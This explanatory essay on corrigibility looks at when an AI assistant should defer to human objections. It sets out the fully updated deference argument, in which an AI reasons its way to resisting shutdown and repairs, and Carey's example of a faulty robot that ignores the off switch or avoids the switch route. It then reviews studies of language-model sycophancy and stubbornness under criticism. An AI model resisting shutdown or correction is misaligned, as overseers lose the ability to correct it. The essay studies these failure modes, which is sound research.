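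Expectation-based updating can also lead agents to opposite beliefs. In *Knowledge through social networks*, Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2024) simulated populations of 30 to 90 agents whose only aim was to be accurate. They called a population polarised if at least one agent was more than 99.9% sure that a claim was true while another was more than 99.9% sure that it was false. Among agents that never communicated, polarisation occurred only when they used expectation-based updating to revise their trust. Two identical assistants could become certain of opposite things about what people want because they happened to receive different early evidence.

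### The problem of fully updated deference

An AI can also stop deferring while believing that people are completely reliable. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has long made this point in arguing against the idea that uncertainty about values will keep an AI under control. *Problem of fully updated deference*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, explains it with an AI that considers three possible utility functions equally likely and believes that people know which is correct.

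The AI begins to pursue the first goal, and its programmers reach for the off switch. The AI concludes that the first goal was wrong, which leaves the other two with a probability of 0.5 each. Suppose pursuing the correct goal is worth 1 and pursuing the wrong one is worth 0. If the AI guesses, or divides its efforts evenly, it can expect 0.5. If it lets people switch it off, they will pursue the correct goal themselves but might achieve only 0.8, because they are less capable than the AI. Since 0.8 is more than 0.5, the AI should so far accept being switched off.

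But it could also avoid the switch, study people until it knows which goal is correct, and then pursue that goal itself. This is worth nearly 1. The AI had a reason to defer only because people knew something it didn't, and learning what they know removes that reason. An AI that foresees this has a reason to resist being switched off while it is still uncertain.

If the AI would eventually learn the right values, people might have little reason to stop it. Deference matters most when the learning procedure is faulty, so that the AI would reach the wrong values even with all the evidence it could collect. Such an AI would treat an attempt to switch it off as more evidence, update on it, and carry on. It would also resist repairs to the procedure, because the repaired version would pursue different values.

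Making the AI believe it can never learn the correct goal doesn't help. The AI defers because it believes people's behaviour follows the correct goal, but if so, it can learn the goal by watching them. If nothing could resolve its uncertainty, it would average over the remaining possibilities and behave as though it had a fixed goal. Arbital suggests that the AI would need to believe its own reasoning will go wrong even after it has taken people's objections into account. When the entry was written, nobody had worked out how to build such a belief.

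### The exchange between Yudkowsky and Russell

Stuart Russell, who founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, disputed this argument with Yudkowsky. The blogger Scott Alexander published their exchange in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). Alexander illustrates Yudkowsky's argument with an AI whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. People tell it that they know the colour and it doesn't, so it should let them switch it off. The AI asks what the colour is, and when they say red, it kills everyone and makes red paperclips.

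Russell objected that this AI is certain of something absurd. It could be sure that people want paperclips only if its designers had given every other possibility a probability of zero. An AI that started with a broad range of possibilities would remain uncertain, and it would act cautiously and ask permission while it could still learn more. It would also, by the off-switch theorem, let people veto a plan to keep observing them, unless it already knew what they would decide. Russell saw no problem with the observation if it were guaranteed to be harmless.

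Yudkowsky replied that an AI will stop asking, even if it is still uncertain, once it expects more evidence to be worth less than what it would give up to get it, and that it can predict when this will happen. He also thought that any learning rule anyone could currently write down would settle on values so far from human ones that an AI maximising them would destroy everything people care about. A perfect rule would produce an AI that nobody needed to switch off, but if the programmers had left out one line, the AI would not let them add it.

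The two also disagreed about how much harm a small error would do. Russell argued that if the AI's values were slightly wrong but still gave people 99.9% of the possible benefit, people would be far better off than without it. That is true by definition, because he measured the error by its consequences. But a small gap in the AI's knowledge might have large consequences. An assistant that understood all of its owner's wishes except the wish to keep old letters might burn every letter in the house.

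Alexander didn't pick a winner, but he thought the dispute depended on whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct. Yudkowsky's argument works if that can happen, and Russell's works otherwise. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that very different values can fit the same behaviour gives some support to Yudkowsky, because an AI can't tell those values apart by observing more behaviour. But the proof doesn't show that every rule a designer might choose will end in disaster. Yudkowsky predicted that the rules people know how to write would, but he didn't prove it.

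### A faulty reward function that ignores the off switch

An agent can keep a wrong model despite correction, even in a very small example. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2018) describes a robot in an assistance game that can take a safe option worth 1 or a risky option whose value depends on θ, a fact about the person's preferences. The value of θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only the person knows which.

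| | Real value of the risky option | Value according to the faulty robot |
|---|---|---|
| θ = 0 | 2 | 2 |
| θ = 1 | −50 | 54 |

In 10% of cases, the robot has the faulty values in the last column because the programmer typed a plus sign instead of the minus sign in 2 − 52θ. Half of those robots serve someone for whom θ is 1, so there is a 5% chance that the robot takes the risky option and the person loses 50, which is an average loss of 2.5. The other 95% of cases are worth at most 2 each and so add at most 1.9 to the average, which leaves the expected total negative whatever the person does.

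Adding an off switch that the robot may choose to obey doesn't help. Under the faulty values, the risky option beats the safe one whether θ is 0 or 1, so a rational person would never tell the robot to stop. The robot assumes that people give random orders less than 1% of the time, but it can only explain "stop" as one of them, so it carries on. Its procedure for learning from people works as designed, but none of the possibilities it considers would make the order sensible.

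The deference theorems of Hadfield-Menell, Milli and their colleagues don't cover this robot, because the theorems assume that the AI's beliefs about the person's values are correct. Carey argues that this assumption is too much to rely on, since people want an off switch precisely for when other safeguards have failed.

Carey also describes a fault that would be missed by the check from Milli and colleagues, which compares a person's orders with the robot's model during a trial period. Suppose an assistant stores "put the papers away" and "shred the papers" as one act, "clear the papers", and always shreds when it clears. While it is still following orders, the owner always tells it to put the papers away. The assistant records "clear" each time, finds that it predicts the owner perfectly, and concludes that its model is sound. When it later starts to use its own judgement, it shreds the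 papers.

### When disapproval is too surprising to dismiss

Defenders of value learning reply that a good reasoner should notice when its model fails. Suppose people who seem frightened and well informed insist on switching an AI off, and the chance of that under the AI's model was one in a billion. The AI should suspect that it has left something out. If it had assigned a 0.1% probability to its list of possible human values lacking something important, and a 10% chance to such a reaction in that case, the odds after the reaction would be about 100,000 to 1 that something was missing. The AI could then look for new hypotheses that fit both the old evidence and the new.

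On this view, an AI that is hard to persuade is working properly, because a drunk or a small child should not be able to shut down an important system on a whim. It would keep deferring to people who had good reasons, and would stop deferring only to those who repeatedly made unreasonable demands.

The reply is convincing when the AI's model rules out the reaction, but models of human error make almost any reaction unsurprising. In the example with ten objections to ten plans, the assistant gave them a probability of about 1 in 31, far higher than one in a billion. For an always-right owner, the probability would have been 1 in 10^20. If an error model can account for anything an owner says, nothing the owner says can show that the assistant's other beliefs are wrong.

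The assistant would do better to include its own errors among the possible explanations for a correction. Philosophers call evidence about the quality of one's own reasoning higher-order evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* gives the example of a pilot in an unpressurised plane wondering whether she has enough fuel. If she learns she may be short of oxygen, she has reason to doubt her answer even though the fuel gauge hasn't changed. Being told "stop" can similarly give an assistant reason to doubt its own reasoning.

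Suppose the assistant allows a 5% chance that it misunderstands this kind of plan so badly that 90% of the plans it would call 99% safe are really bad. After the owner objected to ten such plans, it would assign a probability of 0.22 to the owner always being right, instead of practically zero. If it had also started with a probability of only 0.01 that the owner was a liar and 0.49 that they were confused, the probability that the owner is always right would be 0.71. The drawback is that the assistant can never be more than about 95% sure that such a plan is safe before it gets feedback.

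Designers still have to build this kind of self-doubt into the model. The robot with the wrong sign would need to consider that its reward function might be wrong, but a designer who could list every possible error would probably have fixed most of them. Russell's supporters can say that a broad enough starting point covers errors nobody listed, but Carey points out that reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable. Real systems will use approximations, which can contain their own mistakes.

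### What the remedies cost

A designer could set a minimum level of trust, so that the assistant never dismisses a person entirely, however often they disagree with it. This would stop trust from falling further with each objection. The simulations with fixed trust suggest that the assistant might lose little accuracy by learning less about its sources, at least when those sources are right more than half the time.

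But a modest floor on how far the assistant trusts its owner's verdicts would not make it obey when it is confident. With the payoffs of the shelf example, an assistant that is 99% sure will change course only if it believes the verdicts are at least 98% accurate, so a lower floor would not stop it from clearing the shelf. A floor that high would require it to trust a confused owner, or someone who had broken into the flat, almost completely.

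Another remedy is for the assistant to record how often it expects people to object before it makes any proposals, and to return to obeying orders if they object much more often. In the example where it was 99% sure but only 60% of its plans were good, it would expect objections from 29 owners in 100 and get about 46. Chance alone would produce such a gap less than once in a thousand times.

The test works best with many people, because a single always-right owner who objected to 40% of the plans would look like a coin-flipper, which the assistant already thought the owner was quite likely to be. The test can give false alarms when an assistant moves to a group of unusually cautious people, and anyone who wanted to disable the assistant could trigger the alarm by objecting to everything. The test would miss the assistant that confuses storing with shredding, because that assistant and its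 owner appear to agree.

The remaining option is for the assistant to defer regardless of who it thinks is right. In Carey's example, the programmers can hard-code the robot to shut down when told to, so the person doesn't have to convince it of anything. The person then orders the safe option, and orders a shutdown if the robot takes the risky one anyway. A working robot scores 1 and a faulty one 0, for an average of 0.9.

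The robot may still try to avoid the switch. A faulty robot will take a route where the person has no chance to press the switch, if there is one, because it expects that someone might press it by mistake. Giving the robot a large reward for shutting down makes even a working robot shut itself down. A more careful scheme gives it exactly the reward it would have expected from carrying on, so that it has no preference either way. But then a trivial side effect can determine whether it accepts the switch. In Carey's version, the robot accepts the switch if avoiding it carries a penalty of 0.01, and avoids it if doing so gains 0.01.

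Carey therefore recommends a small shutdown module that can override the rest of the system and is simple enough for programmers to verify. Even if the system's values or beliefs are wrong, it should have no incentive to remove the module and a slight incentive to keep it. Carey thinks such a design is feasible but does not provide one. The module relies on far fewer things going right than a complete model of human values and errors does, but it only stops the system and can't teach it what people wanted.

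Binding deference also blocks good acts when the person is wrong. With the usual mix of owners, the cost depends on how often the assistant's plans are really good, whatever its own confidence:

| Plans that are really good | Acting alone | Obeying the owner |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| 83% | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 60% | −0.20 | 0.19 |

If designers could be sure that the assistant was right 99% of the time, a binding "stop" would waste more than a quarter of the assistant's value. They usually can't be sure, and the assistant's confidence is poor evidence that it is right, for the same reason that its confidence was a poor basis for judging the owner.

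The stakes can matter more than either side's accuracy. If the harm from a bad act were 50 instead of 2, obeying the owner would be worth 0.56 and acting alone 0.49, even for an assistant that really was right 99% of the time. Designers could make "stop" binding for acts that might do great harm and let the assistant use its judgement about old papers. But people would have to draw that line in advance, because an assistant with a faulty model may also be wrong about which acts are dangerous.

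## Testing how language models weigh disapproval

In the examples so far, each assistant's error model could be read from a table. If a language model has an error model, researchers can't read it that way, so they have to disagree with the language model and measure how much its answers change.

### Measuring the weight of one objection

The measurement takes four steps:

1. Ask a question and record how confident the model is in its answer.
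2. Tell the model that someone disagrees, and how often that person is right.
3. Ask again, and record the model's new confidence in its original answer.
4. Compare the change with the one that Bayes' rule requires.

Suppose a model is 80% confident in its choice between two answers, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time picks the other one. The adviser would disagree 30% of the time if the model were right and 70% of the time if it were wrong. The model's odds of being right should therefore fall from 4:1 to 12:7, so it should keep its answer but lower its confidence to about 63%.

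If the model's confidence instead falls from 0.80 to 0.40, the drop is 2.4 times the correct drop of 0.17. Its odds have fallen by a factor of 6, which would be the right response to an adviser who is right 86% of the time. The test therefore also shows how much reliability the model's response implies the adviser has.

With some models, researchers can read the probability of each possible next word, such as "a" or "b". They then rescale these probabilities until answers with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. If researchers can't see a model's probabilities, they can ask the same question hundreds of times and count the answers. They should also ask again without any objection, because models sometimes change their answers anyway.

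Many studies only count how often a model changes its answer, which can be misleading. Even "Are you sure?" is evidence of an error if people question wrong answers more often than right ones. Suppose users ask it after 60% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones, a likelihood ratio of 3. A model that was 95% confident should drop to 86% and keep its answer, but one that was 55% confident should drop to 29% and switch. If the second model's first answer was right, these studies would count the switch as a failure, even though the model followed Bayes' rule.

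### Stubbornness and oversensitivity in the same model

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, ran this test mainly on Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. Gemma answered 2,000 questions about which of two latitudes belonged to a city. A second message then told it that another language model, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%, had answered the same question. The other model's answer agreed with Gemma's, contradicted it, or was hidden. The message also either showed Gemma its own first answer or hid it. Psychologists can't hide a person's first answer in this way, because people remember what they said. The other model was fictitious, so the researchers could choose its accuracy and its answers.

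When Gemma couldn't see its first answer, opposing advice moved its confidence much further than Bayes' rule requires, while agreeing advice moved it by about the right amount. Two other models showed the same pattern:

| Size of change, relative to Bayes' rule | Opposing advice | Agreeing advice |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.58 | 1.10 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.40 | 1.26 |
| GPT-4o | 2.44 | 1.08 |

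An adviser with 50% accuracy is like the owner who answers by coin flip, so its advice should have had no effect. Yet when this adviser contradicted it, Gemma 3 12B usually switched its answer unless its confidence was above 0.77. For advisers with 60% and 70% accuracy, the threshold rose to 0.92 and 0.96. Under Bayes' rule, the model should switch only if its confidence is below the adviser's accuracy, so the thresholds should have been 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7.

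When the model could see its own answer, it switched in 39% of the cases where the adviser disagreed, compared with 85% when the answer was masked. Seeing its answer also raised its confidence when it received no advice. This effect disappeared when the message attributed the visible answer to a different model. After subtracting the boost from seeing the answer, Kumaran and colleagues found that opposing advice still counted for about twice as much as it should have, even with the answer visible.

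The results with the answer visible are more relevant to ordinary conversations, where a model can normally see its earlier answers. These results differ a lot between models, with GPT-4o switching its answer 84% of the time when contradicted and OpenAI's o1-preview 36% of the time. All of these models are more than a year old. Their adviser was also another AI whose accuracy was stated, and a model rarely has such a figure for a person who disapproves.

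### Yielding to users, and refusing to

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with users even when the evidence contradicts them. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites earlier studies in which asking "Are you sure?" led chat models to abandon between 10% and 80% of their correct answers, depending on the model and the wording.

The best current models do much better in at least one setting. Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues (2026), in *TrussTutor-Bench*, gave thirteen models 200 engineering problems about trusses, which are frameworks of straight bars like those in some bridges. The models first solved each problem alone. Then they saw a correct solution from a simulated student, who insisted it was wrong because friends, a professor and the textbook's answer key all had a different result. The table gives results for eight of the models:

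| Model | Solved alone | Confirmed the student's correct work |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 95.0% | 98.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.0% | 96.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.0% | 92.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 91.5% | 90.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 78.0% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 65.0% | 73.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0% | 70.5% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 74.0% | 46.5% |

Models sometimes gave in to the student's pressure even on problems they could solve. On problems they had solved themselves, Gemini 4 Argon rejected the correct work 1.6% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 25.5% and GLM-5.3-Flash 50%. Every model also found at least 90% of the errors in flawed solutions when the student just asked whether the work was correct, so the low rejection rates didn't come from approving everything.

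Apostolakis and colleagues used only one wording for the student's protest and asked each model once. They didn't test how often the models would reject correct work when asked neutrally, so the figures may include some ordinary mistakes. The student's message contained evidence as well as pressure, since a textbook's answer key is usually right. A model therefore had good reason to check the work again, but it could do so step by step.

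A model that never changes its answer would get a perfect score on any test that starts only from correct answers. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) therefore also counts how often a rebuttal turns a wrong answer into a right one. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026) similarly tests each question with user pressure toward correct and incorrect answers, and with information that supports or contradicts the model's first answer.

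In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of change in four small open models. After a correct answer, a simulated user suggested a wrong one and asked whether the model was sure. Models that answered incorrectly received a note with evidence for the right answer, presented either as a reference or as the user's own opinion.

| Model | Gave up a right answer under pressure | Corrected a wrong answer after a reference note | Corrected it after the same note as the user's opinion |
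|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

The two Llama models gave up right answers under pressure more often than they corrected wrong ones when given evidence. All four models gave the same evidence less weight when it was presented as the user's opinion.

Training a model to resist pressure often made it worse at accepting evidence. On one set of fact-checking questions, this training cut how often Llama 3.1 8B yielded to pressure by 33 percentage points, but also cut how often it corrected itself by about 50 points. Training for both goals at once helped, but no model improved on both in all four datasets.

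*Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (September 2025) tested LLaMA 2, Mistral and Qwen models on 1,000 questions they had answered wrongly. A simulated user suggested the right answer but said it was unsure. Models trained on examples to resist sycophancy accepted only 27% to 47% of these corrections. Some of the refusals may have been reasonable, since the user was hesitant, but a model that rejects most valid corrections will learn little from disapproval.

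Figures from different studies are hard to compare because small details of a test can affect the results. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that every model it tested yielded more often when the challenge named a specific wrong answer. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that the balance between wrongly yielding and correcting a mistake depends on how much a model is allowed to write before it answers. When a model has room to reason, even a challenge that contains no information can prompt it to reconsider its answer usefully.

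### Whether the source makes a difference

A language model with a sensible error model would give less weight to people who are often wrong, and might even reverse the claims of known liars. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* using multiple-choice questions with four options. They added a hint that a professor, a friend or a dog thought a certain answer was right, and sampled each model's answers hundreds of times. The models were small (two to four billion parameters). The hints also came with the question, so they tested trust in a source rather than the response to criticism.

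The professor's hints had the most influence, and the friend's and the dog's had almost equal influence. In a further test, Guo and colleagues told a Qwen model and a Gemma model how often the source was right. With four options, guessing is right 25% of the time, so a hint from a source that is right less often should count against the answer it suggests. Both models moved towards the suggested answer even when the prompt said the source was never right.

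The models gave more weight to sources with higher stated accuracy, but the increase was far too small. Raising the stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should have multiplied the odds of the suggested answer by 361. On average, it multiplied them by about 4.3 in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma.

Telling the models that a source was dishonest had a similarly limited effect. When the hint came from a malicious actor trying to mislead the model, it still raised the odds of the suggested answer by a factor of about 1.6, compared with at least 7 for the dog's hint. The odds should have fallen or, if the liar expected the model to reverse the hint, stayed the same. Both models moved away from an answer when a professor said it was wrong, so they could use negative information stated directly, but they failed to infer it from the description of the source.

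Larger models also respond to a source's status. In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) attributed misleading endorsements to people at four levels of expertise. Across eleven models, more expert sources caused more errors and made the models more confident in their wrong answers. In *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026) found that three models with eight or nine billion parameters responded in the same graded way to wrong hints on medical questions.

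Trusting a doctor more than a stranger on a medical question is reasonable. The hints in the medical experiment were wrong by design, so any trust in them lowered the score. These results show that the models distinguish between levels of expertise, but not whether they give experts too much extra weight.

Kumar and Chopra (*Authority Bias in Language Models*, 2026) compared a wrong answer from a "verified source" with the same wrong answer from a user who claimed to be an expert. The verified source led seven of eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Grok-4.20, to abandon between 45% and 88% of their correct answers. The user had a smaller effect on most of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted both, although it often gave in to the student in the truss problems. So a developer who has trained a model to stand up to users can't assume that it will resist a false claim in a search result.

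A model may also recognise that a source is unreliable without acting on that knowledge. In more than a million trials with six models, *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) found that the models could reliably detect made-up statistics in isolation. But when they had to weigh several sources against each other, they treated the same statistics as valid, sometimes after pointing out the problem in their own reasoning.

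### Objections about values

Almost all of these experiments used questions with a right answer. If a user disputes a city's latitude, a map can show who is right. If the owner of the papers says, "I don't want the shelf cleared," the owner is usually the best authority, and a model that yields is probably doing the right thing. Training a model to keep its answers about latitudes when users disagree could make it worse at listening to the owner.

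Many real objections combine factual beliefs with values. When someone objects to deleting duplicates because they think the files are originals, a model should correct the belief about the files but accept that the person cares about originals. A test that records only whether the model went ahead would not show whether it had done both.

The few tests outside factual questions mostly concern moral judgement, where the user has a view but no special authority. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) gave four models everyday conflicts and asked who was at fault. Changing the story so that the narrator defended their own behaviour reversed 11.0% of verdicts, and adding that most people thought the narrator had overreacted reversed 11.6%. But adding a trivial detail, such as a conversation taking place over breakfast, reversed 6.9%. Much of the apparent effect of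 social pressure may therefore be ordinary instability in the models' verdicts.

*Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models* (2026) comes closer to testing disapproval, because its simulated users contradicted the model's verdict on a moral question about an image. This made every model less accurate on one dataset but often made models more accurate on another. Most models were right less than half the time on the second dataset, so changing their answers may simply have made them more likely to match the label. Such labels record what a dataset's makers considered right, which a particular user may not accept.

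Researchers could test how a model weighs objections about values without deciding whose values are correct. *BASIL* (2025) separates sycophancy from reasonable changes of mind by checking whether a model's beliefs change consistently with Bayes' rule, and two of its measures don't require knowing the correct answer. In the shelf example, a researcher could ask a model how likely it is that the owner would want the papers cleared. If its answer was 0.8, the researcher could add that the owner judges such plans correctly 90% of the time and has said "stop". The answer should then fall to 0.31, whether or not anything on the shelf mattered.

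The 90% would have to be an assumption, because a good record on factual questions may be weak evidence of how well someone judges their own values. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) has a similar difficulty. It gives fictional informants a track record and asks models to weigh their natural or spiritual explanations of an event. Nothing in the task makes either kind of explanation true, so the paper does not treat it as a mistake when a model relies less on the record for spiritual explanations.

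### Yielding without a theory of the person

If raters prefer answers that agree with them, training on their approval can teach a model to give up its answer when someone disapproves. The model may then appear to have judged that person to be reliable, even if it has made no such judgement.

Guo and colleagues show why the two are hard to tell apart. Suppose training rewards a model for choosing the suggested answer and penalises it for departing from its original behaviour. In theory, the best response to the reward is to multiply the odds of the suggested answer by a constant:

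factor = e^(reward / weight of the penalty)

A Bayesian who trusts a source of known reliability also multiplies the odds by a constant. A reward of 1 and a penalty weight of 0.6 give a factor of about 5.3, the same factor a Bayesian would use for a source that is right 64% of the time on four-option questions.

Guo and colleagues tried this with a small neural network and two artificial sources. The network first learned that one source was informative and the other worthless. It then received the same reward for following either. After this training, it moved substantially towards the worthless source's suggestions, although it had no evidence that the source had improved. They offer this as a possible cause of the behaviour in real language models, whose training records they did not have.

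Reward may be only part of the explanation. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* cites one study in which small base models, which had only learned to predict text, dropped their answers about half the time after a challenge that gave no reasons. Another study found that yielding increased mainly when models were trained on people's preferences. A base model might yield because people in its training text often back down when questioned, which wouldn't require it to estimate anyone's reliability either.

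If a surprising objection makes a model trust the person's next verdict less, as it did for the assistant in the shelf example, that suggests the model has a hypothesis about the person. The model's response to a single objection isn't enough to tell.

Researchers could look for the same pattern in a language model. A simulated user could dispute something the model is almost certain about, then object to an unrelated answer. If the model has lost trust in the user, it should give the second objection less weight than it would have without the first. If the user then answers several checkable questions correctly, the model should give their objections more weight again. A model with a fixed tendency to yield or stand firm would give every objection the same weight.

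Kumar and Chopra found two patterns of activity inside Qwen3.5 27B, one linked to claims from verified sources and the other to claims from users. Removing the first reduced agreement with wrong sources by 70 percentage points and with wrong users by 17. Removing the second reduced agreement with users by 42 points and with sources by 11. The model therefore processes the two kinds of claim differently, but it could do this without estimating how often either speaker is mistaken or lying.
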